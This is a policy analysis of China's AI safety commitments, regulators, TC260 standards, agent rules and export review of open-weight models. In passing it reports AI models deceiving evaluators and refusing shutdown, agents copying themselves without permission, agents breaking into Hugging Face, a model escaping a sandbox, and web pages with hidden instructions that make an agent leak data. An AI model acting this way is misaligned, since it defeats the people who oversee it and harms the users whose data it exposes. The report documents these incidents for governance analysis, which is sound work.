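In 2025 Z.ai counted 20 to 30 full-time technical staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, but declined to describe what the teams did. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour in general, not only its safety. In 2026 Z.ai reported a single "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, who worked on immediate product safety such as stopping jailbreaks. The number may have fallen only because Z.ai counted fewer teams. It did not describe a team that studies longer-term problems, such as loss of control, in either year.

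The company's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has been more willing than most of his foreign counterparts to endorse strong public statements. An open letter of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Zhipu was the only one of the nine companies in the index whose leadership signed. Zhang hardly needs outsiders to explain these risks, and as chief executive he could presumably order his staff to write a framework. He has not done so, which suggests that nobody he answers to has asked for one. Missing the deadline has not obviously hurt the company commercially either, since it listed in Hong Kong in 2026 without a framework.

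### The AIIA Commitments

The AIIA announced its commitments in December 2024. CAICT ties the alliance to the industry ministry, so a company that signs makes its promise in front of people close to one of its regulators. Singer argues that this backing gives the promises more weight than a purely private pledge would have.

In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups, led by CAICT officials, drew up recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline. Singer traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to that work. A company may therefore sign an AIIA text partly to gain some influence over rules it expects to face anyway.

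AGORA reproduces the six commitments in English. In outline, the companies promised to:

1. Appoint a leader responsible for safety, set up specialist teams, define "realistic" risk baselines and manage risks throughout development and deployment. They would also take "appropriate" safety measures when releasing open-source models.
2. Red-team models before each release or update. For large models, they would concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
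3. Protect training data from poisoning (the planting of corrupt material), encrypt operational data, and stop models from revealing private or confidential information.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, test them with simulated attacks, and prepare procedures for security incidents.
5. Disclose how they govern safety, and tell the public what their models can do, where they are suitable, and what their limits and risks are.
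6. Research the safety of new applications, including possible bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the results.

The seventeen companies that signed were six large technology groups (Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent), four newer model developers (DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), five older AI or security companies (360, 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime) and two state-owned telecoms groups (China Mobile and China Telecom). ByteDance signed through its cloud business, so it is unclear whether the promise covers the rest of the group.

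Moonshot AI, which makes one of China's strongest open-weight models, was not among the 20 Seoul signatories and is not on the Chinese industry alliance's list. The companies on that list are described as the first to sign, so Moonshot may have joined later. Critics therefore can't simply hold the company to either text.

| Developer | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | May 2024 | December 2024 |
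| MiniMax | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | December 2024 |
| Alibaba | Not among the 20 | December 2024 |
| ByteDance | Not among the 20 | December 2024, through its cloud business |
| DeepSeek | Not among the 20 | December 2024 |
| Tencent | Not among the 20 | December 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Not among the 20 | Not among the first 17 |

### How close the two texts are

Singer found "sometimes identical language" in the two documents and concluded that the Seoul Commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones directly. AI Frontiers also describes the two sets of commitments as closely matching. Singer sees a pattern, since China also launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. He thinks an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace it to Chinese roots.

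Most of the resemblance between the AIIA Commitments and the Seoul text is in the paragraph of good practices that precedes Seoul's numbered commitments. These practices include red-teaming, securing systems, reporting what models can and can't do, and using AI to address the world's great challenges. The AIIA Commitments contain a version of each, but have almost no counterpart to Seoul's numbered commitments on thresholds and stopping.

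| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 | CnAISDA framework, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels at which severe risks become intolerable, with explanations and examples | "Realistic" baselines that each company defines | As in 2024 |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if mitigations can't keep risks below the thresholds | None | None |
| Severe risks | The stated focus, though companies choose which risks to cover | "Uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, as a subject for research | Misuse of frontier systems in high-risk settings |
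| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before each release or update, with emphasis on general ability and five civilian sectors | As in 2024 |
| Open-source releases | Not mentioned | "Appropriate" safety measures | As in 2024 |
| Disclosure | A published framework by February 2025, and public reporting on how the company applies it | Governance measures, capabilities, limits and risks, with no set document or date | As in 2024 |

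The Chinese wording in the 2025 version, 符合实际需求, means roughly "in line with actual needs", and each company decides what its needs are. A company could set its baseline at the legal minimum and still keep the promise in full. It also doesn't have to do anything in particular if a model falls short, so a baseline could in principle work like a threshold but doesn't have to.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the AIIA's commitment on testing doesn't mention severe threats, though Singer describes both texts as promising red-teaming to identify them. A developer could meet the AIIA commitment as written by red-teaming a model for bad medical advice and faulty legal reasoning, without ever checking whether it helps people make a pathogen.

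In other ways the Chinese companies promised more. Their commitments cover AI models in general, so a company can't avoid them by claiming its model is behind the frontier. They require testing before updates as well as new releases, and give more detail on data and infrastructure. They also cover open-source releases, the most important safety decision for many of these developers, but the call for "appropriate" measures is too vague to rule much out.

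Singer suggests that Chinese officials may have avoided firm red lines to show support for AI companies after the severe regulatory crackdown on the technology industry a few years earlier. This is plausible, and if he is right, Western critics will find it hard to persuade the AIIA to add a rule on stopping while Beijing's priority is growth. They have a better chance of persuading each signatory to publish its risk baselines, since the signatories have already promised to define them and to disclose how they govern safety. The text doesn't expressly require publication, but it would be a modest step for companies that describe the commitments as their code of conduct.

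### The July 2025 framework and the companies' disclosures

CAICT's president presented a revised text of the Chinese commitments on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference, together with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research institute for the electronics industry. They presented it through CnAISDA, China's network of safety institutions. The revised text has seven commitments, and the first five are almost unchanged.

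The new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, covers taking part in global discussions, sharing methods of assessing and preventing risks, and improving public understanding of AI. Foreign advocates can cite it when they ask for meetings or test results, because it gives a Chinese company an officially approved reason to talk to them.

The sixth commitment changed more. In 2024 it covered bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in new applications such as AI agents. The revision replaced all of that wording with promises to study how people might abuse frontier AI systems and to prevent such abuse in high-risk settings. CAICT presented the revision as stronger on frontier risks. It is stronger on misuse, although it names no weapons or types of attack. It is weaker on loss of control, the other main severe risk, because the deleted phrase about uncontrollable elements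 was the closest the original came to addressing it.

According to a reply to the AI Frontiers article, DeepSeek and other major companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the original commitments, seven months after signing them. Such disclosures are useful if outsiders can compare them over time, but these were self-reports to the industry body that organised the pledge. The commitments also don't mention biological or cyber weapons, so even a thorough disclosure might leave out severe risks. CAICT announced that foreign participants at the conference had praised the companies' progress, but this is weak evidence because CAICT was reporting praise for a programme it convened.

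CAICT also said it would work with the signatory companies on further disclosure and on testing and verification to put the framework into practice. If it does this every year and publishes its findings, the AIIA Commitments will be followed up by an organisation with staff, regular contact with the companies and a ministry behind it, which the Seoul Commitments lack. The AIIA Commitments are weaker than the Seoul Commitments but currently have better follow-up, because the Seoul Commitments have no official follow-up. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still gave July 2025 as the date of the AIIA framework's last update, so the wording had probably not changed by then.

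### Did DeepSeek withdraw?

The July 2025 text also led to an argument about DeepSeek. AI Frontiers described the company as "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. It did not claim that DeepSeek had withdrawn, but a reader could easily conclude that the company had signed in December 2024 and refused to sign again seven months later. That would be an alarming sign from a company that had become world-famous in between.

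The reply to the article called this highly misleading. According to the reply, the supposed second round was the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, which no company had signed yet because it set out future tasks. The reply also said the plan came straight after DeepSeek and the others had disclosed what they had done about the first set of commitments.

The published framework supports the reply on the main point. The 2024 text is written in the companies' own voice and lists their names at the end. In the 2025 text, CnAISDA's member institutions launch the commitments, and no companies are named. The absence of DeepSeek's name therefore means little, and Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu are not named either.

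The reply's description of the framework as a work plan goes too far. The framework is written as first-person promises, and those who launched it pledge to treat it as a code of conduct. CAICT's announcement also mentions "signatory companies" without specifying whether they had signed the new text or only the old one. The AI Frontiers article implies that some companies endorsed the new version at the conference, so AI Frontiers may have known of some.

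The Future of Life Institute's index can't settle the question because it has evidently merged the two documents. It lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as signatories of the July 2025 framework, but then describes them as having signed CAICT's commitments in 2024, and quotes a passage on misuse that appears only in the 2025 version.

The safest conclusion is that DeepSeek signed the AIIA Commitments in December 2024. Nobody has shown that it withdrew, or that it accepted the new promise on misuse. A dated list of companies that signed the 2025 text would resolve this, and CAICT could easily publish one. In the meantime, critics have better grounds to complain about DeepSeek's practices, since it has no safety framework and the institute's reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment.

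### Broken promises outside China

Zhipu's failure looks less bad because it was not the only Seoul signatory to break its promises. Mistral signed on the same day, operates under the European Union's AI law and had also published no framework by June 2026. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source developers, because the businesses that use its models decide how to adapt them and which controls to add. Zhipu could make the same argument, but the text both companies signed requires the developer, not its customers, to assess the risks and set the thresholds.

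The leading American developers published frameworks and then weakened them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, a report on the 2026 index, describes a voluntary system that is starting to erode before governments have replaced it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause on its own if necessary with a promise only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also retreated from its commitments.

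Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so they may judge such changes harshly. But the changes are in the companies' published documents and are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Signatories can revise their approach if they explain why, but their promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful.

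Zhipu's failure is worse than Anthropic's. Anthropic's framework still has defined thresholds, named responsibilities and outside review, and critics can compare its versions line by line, whereas Zhipu has published nothing they could compare. This may even have spared Zhipu some criticism, since a company that publishes a detailed framework can be criticized each time it weakens it, while a company that publishes nothing gets the same short entry in the index each year. A manager at a Chinese lab who followed the American debate might reasonably conclude that it was safer to publish nothing.

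The American frameworks are also less voluntary than they were. California now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and the institute notes that companies updated theirs as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Still, the Seoul deadline may have had some effect, because eleven signatories had published frameworks by mid-2025, before California passed its law. Some would have done so anyway, as Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the summit, but companies such as Naver, G42 and Cohere had no comparable record. A public promise with a deadline may have been enough to make those companies publish, though it wasn't enough for Zhipu, whose chief executive publicly supports stronger limits on AI.

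## Chinese regulators, registration and technical standards

A Chinese developer can break a voluntary promise with few consequences, as Zhipu did when it missed the Seoul deadline, but it can't offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without approval from the CAC. Chinese regulators therefore have far more power over developers than foreign critics do. They have used that power mostly to control content, and requirements on severe risks have reached companies more slowly and in weaker forms.

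### From an expert's warning to a company's duty

*AI Policy in China*, a talk by Concordia AI researcher Ng, divides Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. A new risk usually enters near the bottom, through the writing of scholars and state think tanks, some of whom also advise officials. Senior leaders may also raise it in speeches. Premier Li Qiang argued at the 2025 World AI Conference that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event.

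TC260, the standards committee, collects such concerns in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and possible responses. It has updated the framework every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. TC260 then turns some of these risks and responses into technical standards that tell a company what to test or label. The company faces a penalty only at the last stage, when the CAC uses the standards to judge whether it has followed the CAC's regulations.

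Standards for labelling AI-generated content went from proposal to taking effect in about a year. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) proposed them. Four months later, the committee published a draft list of the standards needed to implement the framework, and Sheehan and Singer report that some of the labelling standards were in force by October 2025. A CAC regulation now requires AI services to label what they generate.

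Another proposal from the same document has made less progress. TC260 suggested registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reached a certain threshold, and requiring them to have safety protections at every stage from design to maintenance. The threshold would have resembled the capability thresholds in Western safety frameworks. But Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China #21* that China's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, concentrated on current harms.

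The difference probably has a practical explanation as well as a political one. Labels are easy to add and check, and officials were already worried about deepfakes, but there is no agreed test for loss of control that TC260 could copy into a standard.

Regulators may also fail to act on expert warnings. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that much of the academic debate has had little influence on policy, and that the CAC has preferred to update the framework rather than issue new binding rules. Not all experts close to the state consider severe risks a high priority. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but made this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

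### What a service needs to register

The duty to register comes from the CAC's generative AI rules of August 2023. It applies to services open to the mainland public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. A company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the service before the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the number has grown since. Apps that run on someone else's registered model go through a simpler local procedure, which 105 had completed by the end of 2024.

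The company does most of the testing itself or hires an outside body to do it. TC260's generative AI standard sets out how. These are the main numerical requirements in its February 2024 edition, which the committee later developed into a national standard:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
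| The model's answers | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, and must reject any source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful. Although the standard is only a recommendation, a company that ignores it will struggle to register.

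A company that fails registration can fix the model and try again, but it can't launch in the meantime, and the delay can hurt more than a modest fine. Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard. If a company breaks the rules after launching, regulators can warn it, order changes, suspend the service or fine it under other laws.

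### What the tests leave out

The standard lists 31 risks that regulators want to prevent. Eight are violations of "core socialist values" and nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice. The violations of "core socialist values" include promoting terrorism, but none of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, hacking or loss of control.

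The questions a model should refuse need to cover only the first two groups. The questions it should not refuse include some on China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

The 2024 edition does mention severe risks. TC260 told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass mark for these risks, so a company could register without showing that it had acted on the advice.

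Adding such questions to the existing test would help only a little. A model that answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse still passes, with a refusal rate of 95 per cent. That may be tolerable when the answers are merely offensive, but even one answer with working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen could be unacceptable. A refusal test also doesn't measure what a model could do once someone has removed its safeguards, which is the main worry with open-weight models.

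Registration doesn't apply to the publication of weights. In a *Science* article covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, noted that China's rules concentrate on AI services and exempt both research and the open-sourcing of models. They also suggested more caution with frontier models because of the "extreme risks" of misuse. China's release reviews and export controls, which are separate from registration, bear more directly on the decision to publish weights.

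In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio article on the new framework, Wang Zhiwei of a technical centre under the CAC listed what regular professional testing did not yet cover properly. His list included poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. This could make companies' self-assessments more trustworthy, but only for the risks on the list.

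### The three safety frameworks

TC260's frameworks cover severe risks far more extensively than the registration tests do. All three versions are guidance, and a company can't be fined simply for ignoring one.

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, a principle on preventing loss of control, and emergency shutdown mechanisms | Keeps the principle, treats self-improving AI as a visible trend, and adds a framework for managing agents |
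| Biological and cyber misuse | AI could help non-experts make weapons, and could automate cyberattacks | Extremists could get weapons knowledge through AI that retrieves documents | Automated, large-scale cyberattacks move into the preface |
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it | Adds that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones | Calls for better safety management of the open-source ecosystem |
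| Legal force | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance, which regulators may use as a benchmark |

The main change on loss of control is that later versions of the framework present the danger as nearer. The first version placed it among ethical risks of the future. Version 2.0 added a principle that an expert commentary on the CAC's website described as protection against threats to human survival, according to The Standard. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance in case it outruns human prediction and control. Version 3.0 also discusses models that deceived evaluators and refused to shut down, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary.

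In 2024 TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. A year later it described the danger in more detail but repeated that advice almost word for word. Filtering training data is sensible, and it is one of the few safeguards that remain after a developer publishes the weights. But much useful biological data is also potentially dangerous, and TC260 didn't explain how to decide what to exclude or how a company should test the result.

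The response to the risks of open-weight models was even weaker. Sheehan and Singer called Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks, but found its only technical countermeasure unsatisfying. TC260 asked for better assessment of how flaws spread from base and open-source models, which would not stop someone from deliberately retraining a model to cause harm.

Companies nevertheless have reason to follow the latest framework. TC260 prepared it with research institutes and companies at the CAC's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising companies. In the Chinese version of the interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he compared it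 to a ruler and advised companies to meet it before regulators measured them against it. A cautious compliance department would probably take that advice, at least where compliance was inexpensive.

### Standards for AI agents

China has moved fastest towards binding rules on control for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In early 2026 an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry warned about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the national cybersecurity emergency centre warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that made the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes these events and a TC260 draft guide on installing, using and removing the software safely.

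TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March. Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the emergency centre, a police research institute and a state body that evaluates information security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrived, and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results.

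Zhou, who now leads the group that writes the standards, also heads a laboratory that already studies severe risks. This gives advocates a very short path from research to rule-making. The laboratory's researchers built two scenarios in which an AI agent might copy itself without permission, and found a tendency to do so in more than half of the 21 models they tested.

However, the group's first priorities were more modest. For 2026, TC260 listed grading AI applications by risk, companies' security capabilities, humanlike AI services, agents, safeguards, and data protection. Work on grading, agents and safeguards could address severe risks, but none of the six priorities specifically covers biological misuse or a model's tendency to evade human control.

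TC260 also published a 90-page report on agent security in the spring. It examined how agents perceive, plan, remember and act, identified 11 threats, and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the threats were practical, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains.

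In May the CAC, the industry ministry and the economic planning agency issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard reports that the policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has since begun to draft a national standard on agent safety. It would be mandatory, unlike the recommended standards that make up most of TC260's work.

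An agent that deletes a user's files is a much smaller problem than one that escapes its developer, but narrow permissions, activity logs and a reliable way to stop the system help protect against both. The CAC has also begun to discuss escape. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of sandboxes (isolated test environments), bypass safety limits and attack outside systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in August researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Concordia AI headlined its next briefing with the regulator's warnings about loss of control and AI's biological risks.

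Wang's statement was more specific than most official language on AI risk, and it described failures that developers can test for. If the mandatory standard includes such tests, testing for severe risks, so far a concern of experts, will become a legal duty for developers of at least one class of system.

### Incident reporting and the Cybersecurity Law

TC260's guidelines, issued in September 2025, give companies a procedure for responding to AI incidents involving harmful content, data security or attacks on AI systems. Companies grade each incident on a four-level scale, from "general" to "especially major", based on the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. The "especially major" level includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security.

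Under practice guidelines, which are not law, companies should form response teams, run drills and monitor their models. When an incident occurs, they should contain it, suspending the service if necessary, and notify regulators of significant cases.

The guidelines mention AI that shares hacking techniques, but classify this as harmful content. They do not discuss other dangerous misuse or loss of control. Concordia AI argues that the procedures could still help companies handle severe risks later. This is plausible, since a company needs a team and a contact at the regulator for any serious incident. But a team trained to remove banned content may not recognise a model that is hiding what it can do.

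China also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. It commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is binding law, but it sets tasks for the government and gives developers no new duties. The same revision raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of existing cybersecurity and content duties to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but it created no duty on severe AI risks.

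### Drafts of an AI law

A general AI law could fill that gap, but China doesn't have one. Three groups of legal scholars have written proposals, but none has legal force.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, has the longest-running project. The planned fourth version of its model law would address the "extreme safety risks" of large models that other applications depend on. Developers would have to monitor and assess risks, and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or failures that spread between systems. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law have also called for frontier safety standards, early warnings and accountability for extreme risks. The two groups increasingly share ideas and people, according to Concordia AI.

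In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University published a shorter proposal, a 13-page "basic law" that would ban some uses, such as terrorism and large-scale illegal surveillance, and leave most details to later regulations. It defines high-risk activities mainly by how people use AI, but also includes systems whose capabilities could cause wider harm. Developers could learn from it to expect extra duties, but not which tests to run.

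Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai see no urgent need to regulate open-source models but think a jump in capability could quickly change that. They propose a permanent centre to assess such models and stricter treatment for those that are both highly capable and dangerous if misused.

The government has shown little hurry to pass a comprehensive AI law. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against such a law. They warned that it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology, and one said that conditions were "not ripe". New drafts may therefore influence standards and CAC rules before they lead to a statute. The drafts give officials ready-made language on extreme risks, but this is useful only if someone with authority adopts it.

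### What Xi meant by loss of control

Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026. At the opening, he called for human wisdom and international consensus to guide AI development, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026). He also used the word 失控 (loss of control). Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, a Romanian account of Reuters' reporting, reports that he has insisted AI must always remain under human control.

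His meaning is open to dispute because Chinese officials use this language to describe several fears. On a literal reading, he was warning that AI systems themselves could escape human control.

Some evidence supports the literal reading. Since 2024, TC260 has described AI seizing power from humans. On 15 September 2026, reporters asked the foreign ministry about American researchers' warnings that AI might kill everyone. The spokesperson called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He did not dismiss the warnings as science fiction or American marketing.

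On a broader reading, Xi also wants the state to keep control of the technology and its effects on society. Sheehan and Singer had already described one of the party's fears as AI escaping human control "and therefore the party's". OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 that humanity could lose control if governments regulated too slowly, but that he mentioned this alongside job disruption, security threats and ethical failures.

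Xi may well have meant both rogue AI and social disorder. The difference matters to developers because fear of rogue AI would call for testing whether a model deceives its evaluators, while fear of social disorder could lead to more filters on what it writes. The speech doesn't require companies to do either. It does make loss of control a safer subject for officials to raise, but it would be wrong to credit the speech with the latest framework, which came out at the same time of year as the previous two.

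### How outsiders and companies reach the drafters

Foreign advocates have no vote in TC260, so they have to reach the people who write its documents, most directly through Chinese experts who already take part. Concordia AI, an organisation with many foreign contacts, is a member of WG9, so its reports on the group come from a participant rather than a detached observer.

Public consultations are another way to influence standards. In January 2026, TC260 invited comments on *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, a draft guide to the safe use of AI applications. A foreign organisation can send detailed comments in Chinese or persuade a Chinese partner to do so. A workable test or a precise definition would probably be most useful, since drafters need usable text more than another warning.

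International standards can introduce the same ideas in a less politically sensitive way. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on how organisations should manage AI, as a national standard in 2024. Zhou's interest in mutual recognition is another argument for international standards, because a Chinese company that sells abroad would save money if one set of tests satisfied several governments. No foreign proposal on severe risks has yet clearly become a Chinese requirement through any of these routes.

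Companies have much better access. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group, Xiaomi and ByteDance's cloud business helped draft that guide. Their engineers know what is technically possible, so TC260 has good reason to include them. The companies can also keep out a requirement that would be expensive or delay a launch.

Regulators considerably softened their rules on humanlike AI services, such as digital companions, between the draft and the final version. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for humanlike AI in general. The final version, issued with four other agencies in April 2026, applied only to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and exempted everyday tools such as tutoring bots. The draft had required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user was considering suicide. The final rules call for the company to take "necessary" measures and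 notify a guardian or emergency contact.

Concordia AI had expected regulators to drop requirements that companies would find difficult to implement at scale. The changes fit that explanation, but they don't prove that a particular company asked for them. The regulators still banned virtual partners and family members for minors and required parental consent for users under 14.

Ethics review requirements, by contrast, became stricter. A draft had required institutions to set up AI ethics committees only "where conditions permit", but the industry ministry and nine other bodies removed this exception in the final rules of April 2026. A committee must now review a company's AI projects before work begins, and some high-risk projects need an additional expert review. This happens much earlier than registration and could cover research that never becomes a public service. Its effect on severe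 risks depends on standards that CAICT and others are still preparing.

These examples suggest that regulators will insist on a costly rule when they consider the harm politically important, as they do with harm to children. Advocates for severe-risk rules have to show that severe risks are politically important too, and it helps if companies can follow the rules they propose.

### Political control and severe risks

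The main objection to relying on this channel is that the party built it to protect its own power. Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they doubt that this will change. The latest framework covers ideological security and "cognitive warfare" as well as dangerous AI. According to OhmyNews, it also lists foreign export controls among the risks inherent in AI because they can interrupt supplies. A regulator that defines safety this broadly could tighten its rules every year without reducing the risk of a biological attack.

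The usual reply is that regulators could use the same system to enforce other rules. The CAC can already keep a service off the market, demand test results and order changes after launch. It could require tests for biological misuse without a new agency or law by adding them to the standard that companies already follow. Few Western governments already have a similar approval system.

The reply is right about the state's power over companies but too optimistic about the rest. Testing for severe risks requires biologists, cybersecurity specialists and access to models without their safeguards, and a list of banned keywords provides none of these. The testing also has to happen before a developer publishes its weights, but a developer only has to register if it launches a public service. Because companies' filings are confidential, outsiders could not easily check whether a new requirement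 had changed anything.

Helping the CAC build better tests also raises a moral problem, because it may help the CAC censor more effectively. The methods for making a model refuse dangerous requests work equally well on political ones. Narrow proposals reduce this problem. For example, a test of whether a model can break out of a sandbox or help someone produce a pathogen has little use in political censorship. A general demand for "safer" models would leave the CAC to decide what safety means.

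## State review of open-weight releases and model exports

A company must register a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public, but this requirement doesn't cover publishing a model's weights without offering a service. In 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began to address this gap with draft export controls that cover the weights of the largest and strongest models.

### Why the release decision matters most

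A developer can't filter or monitor the copies of a model that people have downloaded. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can trace them. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face.

In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, 2026, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

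A senior engineer at Zhipu countered, in comments to Cheung and Wang, that most people lack the computing power to run China's largest models on a scale that would threaten the country's security, and that the United States, which has the power, already has stronger models. The argument is a reasonable answer to fears about a rival state. It is less convincing about criminals, who may need only one rented copy, and it leaves out victims in other countries.

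An open-weight developer therefore has to take most of its precautions against severe risks before it uploads the weights. It can remove hazardous material from the training data, warn the owners of vulnerable software, or withhold the weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method eliminates the risk. An authority that can delay a release can insist on such steps while they can still help.

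### The tiered approach

Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving towards what Chinese scholars call tiered governance. Developers would release basic models freely, the state would review frontier models for security, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a detailed review system in May 2026, at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file paperwork. Strategic and frontier technology would be subject to export controls and a security assessment. Developers would normally not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

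Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a negative list based on what a model could help someone do. It would bar companies from publishing weights that could help people synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. This is close to the capability thresholds in Western safety frameworks. As worded, though, the test for vulnerabilities could cover almost any strong coding model, so a regulator would have to decide what level of skill to prohibit.

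The two proposals could lead to different decisions. A small model that specialises in pathogens might be dangerous without being strategically important. Chen's tiers would stop it less readily than a huge general model, which might be a national asset without adding much to what criminals can already do.

When Cheung and Wang wrote in August, it was still mostly legal scholars who discussed tiered governance, although Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, had begun explaining it to the public.

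### From the July consultations to the October draft

Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. According to a summary by the risk-analysis firm RANE, officials were considering export restrictions or licences for both open and closed models. They also discussed making the theft or leak of model technology an offence under the National Security Law, and restricting funding for AI start-ups.

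The talks did not delay the next major release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 nine days after the report and uploaded the weights on 27 July, one day ahead of schedule.

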